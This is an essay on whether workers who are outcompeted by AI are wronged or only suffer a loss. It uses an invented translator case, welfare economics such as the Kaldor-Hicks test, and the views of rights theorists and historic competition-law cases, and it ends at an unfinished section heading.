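# Is being outcompeted by AI a wrong or only a loss?

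## The difference between losing out and being wronged

AI outcompetes a person when customers or employers choose an AI system because it does that person's work better or more cheaply. The person may lose income, standing and the value of a skill that took years to learn. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about whether this is a wrong or only a loss. On one view it is ordinary bad luck, like a shopkeeper's when a better shop opens across the street, while on another somebody has wronged the person. There are also positions in between, because people can have a claim to help or protection even when nobody has mistreated them.

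An invented case helps separate these possibilities. A translator earns 60,000 a year from a group of regular clients. An AI firm begins to sell translations that the clients find just as good, and they move all their work to it for a total of 6,000 a year. The translator takes the best job still open to her, which pays 35,000.

The situation of real translators is messier. Fan Wenyang (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, cites a report on the Chinese industry which found that companies now deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks wholly by machine, and about 40% as a machine draft that a human edits. The industry's output shrank in 2025, though the statistics leave out technology companies that sell AI translation. Huxiu's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four translators, reports that rates for written work fell by more than half, from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters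 to 150–200 or less. AI is not the only cause, since the pandemic and the retreat of foreign companies from China also took work away. But one of the four, who specialised in medical translation, can now charge 8,000 yuan for a day's interpreting, compared with a rate of 3,500 in 2017.

### Loss, wrong, claim-right and liberty

Here, a loss is a setback to someone's interests, whatever caused it. Philosophers often call this a harm. The invented translator loses 25,000 a year, and a flood or an illness could have cost her the same. She also loses things not included in that figure, such as the daily use of a skill she was good at. One translator in the Huxiu article, a talented interpreter who has moved to another field, regrets that a personal dream lost out to the industry trend.

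A wrong is a violation of a duty owed to a particular person, and it entitles that person to complain and seek redress. Not every wrongful act wrongs someone in this sense. Cornell (2020) points out in *Competition Wrongs* that a tax evader acts wrongly, but no particular person can demand an apology or damages for it. People can also suffer a loss without being wronged, as the runner-up for a job does if the contest was fair. Someone whose neighbour secretly reads her letters and does nothing with them is wronged, though perhaps she loses nothing.

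To find out whether anyone wronged the translator, one has to ask what others owed her, and here the word "right" causes trouble. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist who died in 1918, separated several relations that the one word covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives exact definitions of the two that matter most:

- A has a claim-right that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.
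- A has a liberty to do something if and only if A has no duty not to do it. (Hohfeld's own term was "privilege".)

A person's claim-right puts someone else under a duty, while her liberty to do something means only that others have no claim that she refrain. Everyone walking on a beach, for example, is at liberty to pick up a shell, so if one walker gets to it first, the others have no complaint.

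On the facts so far, the translator's right to work as a translator is a liberty. She breaks no duty by offering her services, but it does not follow that anyone must buy them. The AI firm has the same kind of liberty. If one client had signed a contract with her for the whole year, she would hold a claim-right against that client until December, and the client would wrong her by dropping her in March. But if no contracts were running when the work moved, anyone who thinks she was wronged has to name the duty and say who owed it to her, whether the firm, the clients or the state.

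### Four things she might ask for

If she does complain, she could be asking for quite different things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

She might ask that neither the clients nor the firm use the AI for this work. That is a large demand because it would replace the firm's liberty to sell with a duty not to sell.

She might leave the AI alone and ask for compensation, which is payment owed to a person for a particular loss and set by the size of that loss. Here it would be 25,000 for each year the loss lasts, even if she had a rich spouse or a large inheritance.

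Relief is help owed to a person because of present need, whatever its cause. On 35,000 a year she may not qualify. A neighbour made poor by illness would qualify on the same terms as one made poor by AI. A right to relief is a claim-right to be provided with something, and the duty to provide it falls most naturally on the community and need not involve the AI firm.

Or she might want a say in the decision, through a hearing, a vote, or even a veto. A veto would be what Hohfeld called a power, an ability to change what other people may or must do. She could accept the technology and the loss of income and still object that others made the decision without her.

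### The numbers, and what they leave open

The clients used to pay 60,000 and now pay 6,000, so they gain 54,000. The AI firm takes in 6,000, spends 4,000 providing the service and gains 2,000. The translator loses 25,000. The gains exceed the loss by 31,000. This equals the saving in resources, since the translations used to take up a year of labour worth 35,000 elsewhere and now take up 4,000 of the firm's resources.

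Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on a third party that works only through prices. The firm has made her skill worth less on the market without touching her or her property. Cornell quotes an example from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal economist. If a petrol station opens opposite another and draws away its customers, one owner's loss is the other's gain and society is no poorer. If the newcomer instead destroyed the rival's pumps, there would be fewer pumps in the world. In the translator's case, 25,000 of the clients' saving is a transfer from her to them, and only the rest is new wealth. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, a column on libertarianism.org, draws the usual policy conclusion that governments may have reason to tax or regulate effects that bypass the price system, but should do nothing special about pecuniary ones, which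 are a sign that competition is working.

That conclusion leans on a way of adding up gains and losses known as the Kaldor-Hicks test, after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who both published versions of it in 1939. A change passes if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Kaldor's own example, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* recounts it, was Britain's repeal of its Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. The switch to AI translation passes easily:

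| | Nobody pays the translator | The clients pay her 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | +54,000 | +29,000 |
| AI firm | +2,000 | +2,000 |
| Translator | −25,000 | 0 |
| Total | +31,000 | +31,000 |

Passing the compensation test does not settle whether the winners must compensate the losers, because the total gain is the same either way. Kaldor thought this was a political choice on which economists had no special authority. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, observed that reformers had usually not compensated the losers, so that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He also denied that any generally acceptable principle could determine when they should. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), in *Pareto's compensation principle*, showed that Vilfredo Pareto, whom some economists credit with inventing the test, took a stricter view in 1894, holding that compensation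 should count only if someone actually pays it.

Hicks did give one reason for not compensating people who lose out to inventions, which is that they should have allowed for the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) in effect reply that workers cannot insure against it. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would insure against inventions that wreck their wages, and the winners would compensate the losers when such an invention came along. Real workers cannot buy this insurance. It is hard to write a contract about a machine that does not yet exist, innovators know more about what is coming than anyone who might share the risk with them, and innovators would have little reason to innovate if they insured away all their winnings. Because this insurance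 is missing, a pecuniary externality can be a real inefficiency, and compensating the losers can bring the economy closer to what complete markets would have delivered. It therefore seems harsh to blame a translator for not buying insurance that nobody sold, though Hicks's point still has some force because she could have saved more or kept up a second trade. Even if compensating her would be efficient, that does not prove that anybody wronged her.

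Another objection to compensating the translator concerns what she lost. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?*, a paper on international trade, argues that people confuse the costs of taking part in a competitive economy with the loss of property or entitlements, and so wrongly conclude that fairness or efficiency requires compensation. If the translator's 25,000 is a cost of that sort, nobody took anything that was hers. The table can't show whether it is, because the figures would be the same either way.

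Nearly all the money went to the clients. The firm, the obvious target for her anger, gained only 2,000. If the law made the firm cover her loss, it would have to charge 31,000 instead of 6,000 to keep its profit, and the clients would still save 29,000. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find something similar in a model of a whole economy. They list translation among the tasks that AI can replace. As AI improves, total output rises, but the wages of replaceable workers fall in absolute terms and those workers move into tasks that AI does not do. Taxes and transfers could leave every worker better off. But if a monopolist sells the AI, the monopolist's early profits are too small to make up the workers' losses, and the rest has to come from a tax on the people whose labour goes into building AI.

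In the version of the model where AI firms compete, the size of that tax depends on the aim. Keeping displaced workers at their old level of consumption requires a tax rate that rises at first and later falls, because a fixed sum is a smaller share of a richer economy's income. Giving all workers an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising. Only the first aim is compensation in the sense used here, because the second gives displaced workers more than they lost.

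The test has known weaknesses. It counts a unit of money the same whether it goes to a rich innovator or a poor worker. It also ignores the cost of moving the money, and Korinek and Stiglitz warn that if redistribution wastes enough, no payment can make everyone better off. In the translator's case, the winners stay ahead as long as the waste is below 31,000. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change alters the mix of goods, the change and its reversal can both pass the test. This could happen with a technology that shifts many prices at once, though not in the translator's simple calculation, which has one kind of gain and holds all other prices fixed.

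Widespread displacement may also make the sum too optimistic. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that depend on spending by the workers they replace through automation. In the model, the lost spending lowers profits as well as wages, and competing firms automate more than is good even for themselves. This excess disappears when there is only one firm. One translator's spending is too small to matter, and her clients have 54,000 more to spend. The worry applies when many people lose their incomes and the savings from automation are not spent.

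### Changing the facts

In the simplest version of the story, the firm trained its AI on licensed text. Everyone whose work the firm used agreed to the terms, and none of the translator's work was included. If she has a complaint, it is about the competition itself.

Suppose instead that the firm trained the AI on twenty years of her published translations without asking her. The numbers in the table would not change. But if she had the right to withhold those translations, she can now complain of appropriation, which means taking or using what belongs to someone else without permission. She could make that complaint even if she had kept all her clients.

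Or suppose the firm told the clients that a human translator checks every page, and none does. The clients have a complaint, and 54,000 may overstate their gain. Does she have a complaint too, even though nobody lied to her? American law sometimes allows a competitor to sue in such cases. Cornell describes how the juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that was 99.4% apple and grape juice. The label did not mention POM, but the Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

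Suppose, finally, that AI has also taken over every other job she could do. If she then earns nothing, and her free time counts for nothing, she loses 60,000, which is 4,000 more than the clients and the firm gain between them, so the switch now fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Replacing her frees no labour for other work, while the AI still costs 4,000 to run. She could instead match the AI's price and keep her clients for 6,000 a year, but then she would be 54,000 poorer and they would be 54,000 richer, leaving no surplus from which to compensate her. Automating the other jobs presumably brought gains that these figures leave out, but she has no share in them unless someone gives her one.

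### The possible answers

People who consider these cases tend towards one of four answers, some of which are compatible. For example, someone might think that only taking and deceit wrong the translator, and also that the community owes her relief if she becomes poor.

- There is no wrong and no claim. She was free to sell translations, the clients were free to stop buying them, and the 25,000 is what it costs to take part in a competitive economy.
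- There is no wrong, but she has a claim anyway. The clients did nothing they had a duty not to do, and it may still be unfair for them to keep the whole 54,000 while she bears the loss, or for a rich society to leave her in need.
- There is a wrong only where somebody took something or broke a rule. With licensed text she has no complaint. With copied translations or deceived clients she may have one, though it is a further question how much of the 25,000 it covers, since an honest firm might have won her clients too.
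- There is a wrong when competition stops serving people. Outselling someone is acceptable because of what competition does for everyone, including those who lose a particular round of it. On this answer the licensed AI that leaves her with no work at all may be the worst case, although its makers took nothing and told no lies.

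## The case that fair competition wrongs no one

Most people who deny that anyone wronged the translator start from the idea that nobody has a right to customers. The liberty view holds that a competitive loss is not a wrong, because nobody has a claim-right to customers, jobs or market share. A competitive loss is one that a person suffers only because customers or employers preferred someone or something else. People who hold the liberty view can still favour generous help for those who lose out, since they reject only the complaint against the competitor or the customers.

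The argument runs as follows:

1. One person wrongs another only by breaking a duty to that person.
2. Customers and employers have no duty to give anyone their custom or a job, unless they have promised it.
3. People who win customers only by offering something the customers prefer, without force, fraud or theft, break no duty to their rivals.
4. A competitive loss comes about only through such offers and such choices.
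5. Therefore nobody wrongs a person by causing that person a competitive loss.

The simplest version of the translator's story fits these premises. The clients who left had promised her nothing, and the AI firm used licensed text and told no lies. Premise 1 comes close to the definition of a wrong, although Cornell argues that a competitor can wrong someone without violating any of their rights. Premises 2 and 3 are harder to justify. People usually have a duty not to ruin one another, so it is not obvious why ruin by lower prices should be an exception.

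### Why a rival need not hold back

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). Whoever gets into an overcrowded profession, or wins a place by competitive examination, benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Yet society "admits no rights, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this suffering. Mill allowed society to interfere only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force, which it is against the general interest to permit. An AI firm that lied to the translator's clients would commit fraud, and her own assistant would presumably commit treachery by selling the firm her client list.

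Mill's reason was that mankind does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about this kind of consequence. He called trade "a social act" within society's jurisdiction, and he rested the case for free trade on different grounds from the principle of individual liberty. He thought sellers should be free because freedom makes goods cheap and good. This argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that competitive loss is never a wrong, whatever competition does for society. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006) makes the point against libertarians who build their theory on rights. Mill and other nineteenth-century thinkers saw economic competition as a problem and defended it by its consequences, so a libertarian who rejects that kind of reasoning can't use their defence.

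In "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined two people walking along a road who see a ten-dollar bill twenty yards ahead, with no clue to its owner. Neither has a duty to let the other pick it up, so both may run for it, but neither may injure the other on the way. Hart thought all morally acceptable economic competition involves rights in this weak sense, which is Hohfeld's liberty.

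The example relies on Hart's account of rights. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights Notes for March 22* explain that, for Hart, a right is a justification for controlling another person's freedom. Hart concluded that if people have any moral rights, they must all have an equal natural right to freedom. If the translator had a right to her clients' work, she would be entitled to control how they spend their money and whose words they print. A promise from them could give her that control for a year, but it is not obvious that their long use of her services or her need does.

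This gives defenders of the liberty view an answer to Wolff that does not appeal to consequences. A client's custom consists of the client's own choices, so anyone else who owned it would own part of the client's freedom.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman who turns down one suitor for another, partly because the second is cleverer and better looking, advantages he did nothing to earn. Nozick denied that the rejected man has a legitimate complaint of unfairness, or that other people should have to pay for cosmetic surgery to even his chances. If Nozick is right, it doesn't help the translator's case that the AI never studied or struggled for its fluency, because the winner of a fair competition need not deserve to win.

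Love and work differ in ways that weaken the comparison. An enforceable claim on another person's affection would be monstrous, but many countries give employees a claim to notice or severance pay, and few people find that monstrous. Those claims are against the employer who ends the job, not the person who gets it next, so they don't undermine Nozick's point about rivals.

Arthur Ripstein, a Canadian legal philosopher, rejected the idea that harm is what makes an act wrongful. In "Beyond the Harm Principle" (2006), which Cornell quotes, he listed harms that wrong nobody:

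- One person builds a better mousetrap and another loses customers.
- A hotel closes and the restaurant next door suffers.
- Someone gets to the shop early and buys the last of the milk.

Ripstein's concern is interference with a person's "sovereignty", roughly her independence in deciding what to do with what is hers. The maker of the older mousetrap keeps his workshop, his tools and his freedom to sell. He has lost buyers, whom he never controlled. The size of the loss therefore makes no difference. Ripstein accepted this, writing that the winner of a fair contest does not become a despot over the loser, however hard the result is on the loser.

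In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes. When one swimmer gets the blue ribbon, the job or the house on the hill, another who wanted it goes without. Dworkin called this "bare competition harm" and contrasted it with deliberate harm, which he likened to crossing into someone else's lane. He argued that each swimmer may concentrate on his own race even though his winning means that someone else loses, because nobody could even begin to lead a life if people had to avoid causing such harm.

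The translator's own career illustrates this. She presumably took work that other translators wanted. If she had owed each of them a duty to hold back, she could never have started. Giving everyone who wants the work a claim-right to it would not help, because a client with one contract and three applicants would have to wrong two of them. The law could instead protect only people who already have clients, but then newcomers would bear the whole burden, and every established translator was once a newcomer.

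### Schoolmasters, ducks and tea ships

English judges made a similar distinction centuries before any of these philosophers wrote. Boston University School of Law's *Legal History* records a case from 1410 in which two masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a man who had opened another school in the town. They had been charging 40 or 24 pence a quarter for each child, but after he arrived they could get only 12. The local priory had given them their post, and it claimed to have appointed the town's schoolmasters since time immemorial.

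The masters' lawyer argued that the owner of a market can sue someone who sets up a rival market that harms it. One of the judges, William Hankford, answered that if my neighbour builds a second mill and my profits fall, I cannot sue him, though I could if he stopped the water from reaching my mill. He called the first kind of loss *damnum absque injuria*, loss without legal wrong. Another judge, Robert Hill, added that the two masters had no property in their post. He said that someone equally learned who comes to teach children does a virtuous and charitable thing and makes life easier for the people. The masters got nothing, and the court fined them for bringing the claim.

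The case supports the liberty view less clearly than its later fame suggests. Chief Justice William Thirning thought that teaching was a spiritual matter and that a common-law court could not try the priory's title at all, so the masters might have lost anyway. The lawyer's comparison with markets was also legally correct, though limited. A market owner could sue because he held an exclusive privilege, and if the masters had proved in the right court that they held one too, the newcomer might have lost. People were free to compete only where the law had not already given someone a claim-right against competitors. Owners of taxi licences later disputed whether the law had given them such a right.

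In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), the plaintiff kept a decoy pond, which attracts wild ducks so that the owner can catch and sell them. The defendant twice fired guns to frighten the birds away. He argued that he had been standing on his own land and that nobody owns wild ducks. According to the report printed as *Keeble v Hickeringhall*, Chief Justice Holt rejected both defences and compared the dispute to one between rival schools. A man may open a school next to an existing one and draw away its pupils, and this is loss without wrong, "but he must not shoot guns at the scholars" to scare them from going there. In a fuller report, Holt also said that the defendant could have set up his own decoy nearby, since he had as much liberty to use one as the plaintiff had.

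Customers, like the ducks, belong to nobody. The pond owner won anyway, so Holt's decision shows that a person can have a legal complaint about losing something he did not own. The outcome depended on how the defendant had caused the loss.

The House of Lords' *OBG Limited and others v. Allan and others* (2007) explains some of these old cases. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the leading judgment, discussed a defendant in 1620 who scared buyers away from a stone quarry by threatening them with violence and lawsuits, and an eighteenth-century ship's captain off West Africa who fired his cannon at a canoe on its way to trade with a rival ship. In his account, these defendants were liable because they deliberately caused a rival's loss by unlawfully interfering with other people's liberty. The rival's complaint therefore depends on what the defendant did to the customers. The translator would have such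 a complaint if the AI firm had threatened her clients, but it only added to their options by offering a cheaper service.

Lord Hoffmann noted that English law does not make a person liable merely for a bad motive, while American and German law sometimes do. The English rule comes from *Allen v Flood* (1898), where a jury found that the defendants had maliciously got a shipyard to stop employing some workers. The workers still lost, because the defendants had broken no law and induced no breach of contract. In *Tuttle v Buck* (1909), by contrast, an American court let a Minnesota barber's claim proceed when he alleged that a rich banker had opened a rival shop purely to ruin him. Hart's theory seems to fit the American decision better, since according to a summary of his paper, *Hart, Herbert* (2010), the protected freedom does not cover acts "designed to injure" others. Even the American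 rule does not help the translator, because the AI firm wants her clients' money and may not know that she exists.

The nineteenth-century judges took the freedom to compete furthest in the *Mogul* case. In April 1884, shipping firms trading between China and England formed a "conference" that set cargo rates. The Spectator reported at the time that the Mogul company was an original member and that the others excluded it in 1885. The members then gave rebates to shippers who dealt only with them, sent extra ships to ports where Mogul sought cargo, undercut its prices, and threatened to drop agents who worked for it. Mogul sued for conspiracy.

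The Court of Appeal ruled against Mogul in 1889 by two judges to one. In *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co*, Lord Justice Bowen said that a trader may not use fraud, misrepresentation, intimidation, obstruction or molestation against a rival, or deliberately cause someone's rights to be violated. He found that the conference had done none of these. Its members had only fought "a war of competition", and they intended no harm to Mogul beyond what followed from wanting all the tea cargo for themselves. Casebriefs quotes his remark that it would be "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection" to tell people to trade freely but to stop whenever an act would hurt other traders. Lord Esher dissented. Papers Past's *Shipping Case*, a newspaper report from that July, summarises his view that every trader was entitled to a free course of trade and that the shipping ring had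 gone beyond the limits of fair competition.

The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* in December 1891. The Lords held that the agreement was lawful in the sense that it gave Mogul no right to sue, although a majority thought the members could not have enforced it against one another.

The *Mogul* judges protected both the schoolmaster who attracts pupils by teaching them well and the cartel that floods a port with ships until its rival gives up, though the two compete in very different ways. One of the judges, Lord Justice Fry, said that courts had no power to draw a line between fair and unfair competition. Legislatures have since drawn one, and modern British competition law would prohibit an arrangement like the conference. This matters for premise 3, which treats force, fraud and theft as the only ways a competitor can act wrongly. The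 list has grown since 1892, and people who accept everything that Mill, Hart and Holt wrote about honest rivals can still disagree about what belongs on it.

### Whose freedom, when the competitor is a tool

Dworkin allows bare competition harm because people must be free to lead their own lives. An AI translation system, considered as a tool, has no life to lead. (Whether some AI systems might themselves hold rights is a separate question.) If anybody's freedom justifies the human translator's loss, it must be the freedom of the people who make, sell or use the system.

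The clients have the strongest case. If one of them learns English and starts translating her own letters, the translator loses a client but has no complaint. The client might instead learn only a little English and rely on a good dictionary, a program that suggests phrases, or one that writes the whole letter. The tool does more of the work at each step, but it is hard to find the step at which the client acquires a duty to keep paying the translator. The argument for premise 2 doesn't depend on a competitor, since the clients would be equally free to leave if they stopped writing letters abroad.

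Suppose another human translator buys the AI system, uses it to serve fifty clients at a tenth of the old price, and takes all of the first translator's work. This rival is a person leading her own life without interfering in anyone else's, and if Dworkin is right, she wrongs nobody. Then the clients discover that they can use the system without the rival. The first translator is no worse off than before, so it would be odd if removing the middleman gave her a complaint.

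Mill gives another reason to consider the buyers. He thought that most limits on trade raise no question of individual liberty, but he made an exception for measures meant to keep people from getting a particular product, such as the ban on importing opium into China, restrictions on the sale of poisons, and the Maine Law, an American prohibition on alcohol. He wrote that such measures are objectionable because they infringe the liberty of the buyer, not that of the producer or seller. A ban on AI translation would stop the translator's clients from using it, as well as a family that has a letter from a foreign hospital and could never have afforded to hire her.

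The buyers' freedom still has limits. Mill accepted that a seller of poison might have to label the bottle and record the buyer's name and the purpose of the purchase. The freedom not to hire the translator is also different from the freedom to buy any substitute someone might invent. To take away the first, the law would have to force clients to deal with a particular person, which is close to the control over others that Hart thought needed a special justification. To take away the second, it would have to remove one product from sale, which governments do for many reasons.

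Many translators are on a payroll, and their employer is the one who replaces them with a tool. Premise 2 doesn't require employers to keep a job in existence, and a small publisher who would rather spend her money on another editor than on translation is making a decision about her own business. Employees often hold more claims than freelancers, because contracts and employment law promise them notice, consultation or severance pay. An employer who ignores those claims wrongs them, but on the liberty view it owes them nothing more when it automates.

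The developers' freedom supports this case less than it first appears to. Engineers who work on machine translation are leading their own lives as much as the translator is leading hers. But Dworkin argued that nobody could begin a life if *all* competition harm were off limits, which does not show that a person needs the freedom to sell every particular product. An engineer whose government prohibited AI translation of legal contracts could still have a career. A defender of the liberty view can answer that the same is true of any narrow restriction. A shopkeeper could live without the freedom to open on one particular street, but it does not follow that the shopkeeper already there has a claim to keep others out. This seems right about who has a claim, but it also means that the developers' freedom by itself gives no strong reason against a restriction that the public wants for other purposes.

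The swimming image is also misleading about tools. If someone entered a swimming race in a motorboat, the other competitors would object even if the boat stayed in its lane, because the race is meant to find out who swims fastest. A chess player who secretly takes moves from a computer cheats her opponent for the same reason. Most translation clients just want a text translated and are not holding a contest of human skill. But if a buyer asks for human work, as the organisers of a literary translation prize might, a person who submits AI output breaks the rules, and the losing entrants have more to complain about than being outsold.

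### A large firm and a single person

A company has no life to lead either, and Dworkin faced a version of this problem. In a passage that Cornell quotes, he imagined that a supermarket chain chooses to open in the town where he owns a small grocery. He counted the damage to his shop as ordinary competition harm, but in that passage he did not explain it by the chain's need to lead a life. He contrasted it with cases in which other people take over a decision that dignity requires him to make for himself, such as what happens to his body. The chain makes no such decision for the grocer when it decides where to open a shop.

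On this reasoning, whether the loser is wronged depends on whether she still makes the decisions that are hers to make, not on whether the winner is a person, a company or a company with an AI system. The translator still decides what work to offer, at what price and to whom, although the offers she can usefully make are fewer and worse. Dworkin's theory therefore gives two reasons for the same conclusion, and only the one about leading a life is weaker when the competitor is a tool.

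Protecting the firm as strongly as the person would still be a mistake. A law that barred the translator from translating would take away the occupation she had built her life around, while one that barred a large company from selling one service would cost its shareholders money and end some employees' projects. Those people's interests are real too, but fewer of them have their whole working life at stake in that one service. Governments already act on this difference. In England, small shops may open all day on Sunday and large ones for only six hours.

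The example also shows the limit of this argument. Hardly anyone believes that large shops wronged the corner shop by opening for longer where and when the law allowed it. Parliament can have good reason to limit a firm's freedom even if no particular rival has a claim-right to that limit. Mill likewise put trade under society's control but denied that disappointed competitors had any right to be spared the loss. If AI firms have only a weak claim to sell translation, the public may regulate them more readily, and the translator may vote for such regulation. But that does not give her a complaint about sales they made while the law permitted them.

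Size matters more directly when a firm uses it to keep work from rivals. Lord Bramwell, who sided with the shipowners in *Mogul*, conceded that a man may cope with one person's acts and yet "not be fairly matched against several". An AI firm with most of the market could copy the conference's rebate and offer clients a discount on condition that they give no work to human translators. No client would suffer force or fraud, so under premise 3 as it stands the translator would have no complaint. But some clients who would have preferred her for difficult texts at her normal price might now leave her to keep their discount on everything else. Her loss would then not be *only* the result of clients preferring the AI's translations. A defender of the liberty view can therefore exclude such cases from the argument, but must then admit that it covers fewer real markets than its simple statement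 suggests.

### Losing with nowhere else to go

The examples of fair competition seem harmless partly because the loser still has other options. Dworkin's swimmer who misses the ribbon keeps swimming, Mill's failed candidate can sit another examination, and Nozick's suitor may meet someone else. The invented translator had another job to go to, at 35,000. Critics can reasonably suspect that these options persuade readers more than the premises do. In the version of the translator's story where AI has taken every other job she could do, the premises are the same, but the conclusion is much harder to accept.

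In a footnote to his 1955 paper, Hart insisted that competition is not coercion, even when scarcity means that one person's success frustrates another. But he added that the distinction becomes worthless in extreme scarcity. He also thought that freedom from coercion can have no value to victims of unrestricted competition who are too poor to use it, and that it would be pedantic to tell starving people that they are free. He still held that poverty and lack of freedom are two different evils, and that Marxists had confused them.

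Nozick gave a firmer answer with another example about marriage. Twenty-six women and twenty-six men all want to marry, and everyone in each group ranks the members of the other in the same order. The most desired pair choose each other, then the next pair, and so on, until the last man and woman must marry each other or nobody. Nozick held that their choice is still voluntary because the other fifty people acted within their rights, and he said the same of a worker who must take a bad job or starve. As a reply to the translator, this comes close to assuming what it should prove, because she is asking whether others act within their rights when their choices together leave her with nothing.

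A better reply is that the missing duty, to provide her with relief, falls more naturally on the community than on the firms that outcompete her. Suppose she can do ten kinds of work and ten firms automate them one after another. The first firm automates translation and leaves her nine alternatives, so by the argument so far it does not wrong her. The tenth does the same thing, perhaps on a smaller scale, and leaves her none. If only the tenth firm wrongs her, its guilt depends on an accident of timing. If all ten do, the first wronged her while she still had plenty of other work. The firm that took her translation clients also could not support her on its profit of 2,000.

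The critic can object that a hundred factories may together poison a river even if no single factory's waste would have hurt anyone, and that people downstream still have a complaint against each factory. But the factories put waste into water that other people drink, and those people had a right against this however many factories there were. In the translator's case, each firm only makes an offer that some client is free to accept. The comparison does suggest that those who jointly cause a loss should help pay to repair it, and a tax on automation that funds relief would do that without treating any single sale as a wrong.

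The reply works as long as somebody provides the relief. If nobody does, the defender of the liberty view has to tell a destitute translator that the AI firm and the clients have respected all her rights and that her complaint is against the state. Mill wrote that conflicts of interest between individuals "often arise from bad social institutions", but he called them unavoidable while those institutions last and did not hold the winner responsible for them. A critic may ask why people should keep respecting a freedom that has left them with nothing. If the only good answer is that competition normally benefits them too, then the freedom to outcompete them depends on that benefit, as it did in Mill's defence.

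## Competition as a permission that depends on its benefits

The licence view holds that causing someone a competitive loss needs a justification, and that the social benefits of competition normally supply it. Most of the time this gives the same answer as the liberty view. The maker of the better mousetrap owes the old maker nothing, because everyone does better if people can build mousetraps without worrying about putting others out of business. But because the licence to compete depends on these benefits, it can lapse when competition stops providing them. The freedom that Dworkin and Ripstein defended can't lapse in this way, since it isn't granted for a purpose.

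Cornell has worked out this position in detail, though the name is not his. He accepts that a business that wins customers with a better product or price need not answer to the businesses it drives out. But he disputes the explanation that the losers have no complaint because nobody violated their rights. He argues that in some cases a loser has a complaint even though no right was violated.

### Complaints without rights

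Cornell begins with what he calls the standing claim, that a business can have a personal complaint about a rival's misconduct, beyond the complaint any citizen might make. In Florida in the 1970s, the Lehigh Corporation paid for prospective buyers to come and see its properties. A former employee, Leroy Azar, recognised these people in the street by their big envelopes of sales literature and talked them into cancelling their contracts and buying from him. Federal law let them cancel within three days, so Lehigh had no right to keep them as customers, but a court still held Azar liable.

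In another of his cases, Kodak, which had over 60% of camera sales, got the makers of new flash equipment to agree not to disclose it to any other firm. Berkey, a smaller camera maker, sued and won, although Kodak had not lied to it, threatened it or taken anything it owned. This is harder to explain on the liberty view than fraud is, because Kodak and the flash makers had simply agreed with each other.

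Many lawyers would answer that courts allow these suits because rivals have the money and the motive to police conduct that hurts the public. Cornell replies that the cases look like private disputes, since the rival decides whether to sue and the damages depend on the rival's loss rather than the public's. By contrast, when a private person in the United States sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it, the damages depend on the government's loss, and the government can take over the case.

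Courts also reject some rivals' claims. In *Brunswick v Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), bowling alleys complained that a large company had unlawfully bought failing alleys nearby and kept them open. The Supreme Court denied them damages because their losses came from increased competition. Cornell lists the case among the limits on a competitor's standing, but it fits the licence view quite well. If the benefits of competition excuse a loss, a loser should have to show that the loss came from the part of the conduct that harmed the public.

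The second half of Cornell's argument, the independence claim, is that no right of the loser explains these complaints. He thinks a right that explained them should belong to the loser in particular, do more than label the wrong, and describe what the loser lost. A homeowner's right against burglars passes all three tests because it belongs to her and not her neighbour, it lets her decide who comes in, and a burglar takes that control away. Cornell then considers several rights that the losing competitor might have.

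- **Property.** During the First World War, the International News Service copied its rival's war reports and sold them to its own newspapers. The Supreme Court ruled for the rival, the Associated Press, and called the news "quasi property" between the two agencies. Cornell does not say whether the decision was right, but he thinks the idea cannot stretch much further. The juice maker POM did not own its customers. It could not have objected if Coca-Cola had won them with real pomegranate juice, and it had no power to give Coca-Cola permission to mislead them.
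- **A right that rivals follow the rules.** People who sit down to a board game agree to its rules and can hold each other to them. Markets have no such agreement, and their wrongs reach people outside the contest. Static Control made chips for firms that refurbished Lexmark's printer cartridges, and it accused Lexmark of misleading customers about their duty to return used ones. The Supreme Court let it sue in 2014, though it was a supplier to Lexmark's rivals and not itself a direct rival. The proposed right also covers too much, since a firm would violate it by running a false advertisement so clumsy that it damaged only itself.
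- **A right that others contribute fairly.** A rule-breaker enjoys a market that other people's obedience keeps going. But everyone who obeys contributes, so an ice-cream maker would have the same complaint about a software monopoly as the monopoly's rivals. This right also measures the wrong thing. If shoppers confused by Coca-Cola's label had bought no juice at all, Coca-Cola would have gained nothing and POM would still have lost sales.
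- **Legitimate expectations or equal terms.** Nobody can reasonably expect to keep all their customers, and a start-up has no right to compete with Google on an equal footing. A right that everyone face the same rules seems to be a right against the state.

The same difficulty recurs because a right specific to the loser would give her something like ownership of her customers, and any right modest enough to be believable belongs to everybody. Cornell admits that an argument by elimination is never quite complete, since someone could still propose a right not to suffer from a rival's breach of public rules. He calls that right a placeholder because people could use it to name the injury afterwards but not to work out in advance what they may do.

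Cornell's conclusion loosens the usual definition of a wrong, which requires that someone break a duty owed to the person who complains. In his cases, an individual has a personal complaint even though the duty is owed to the public.

### Boxers and a limited licence

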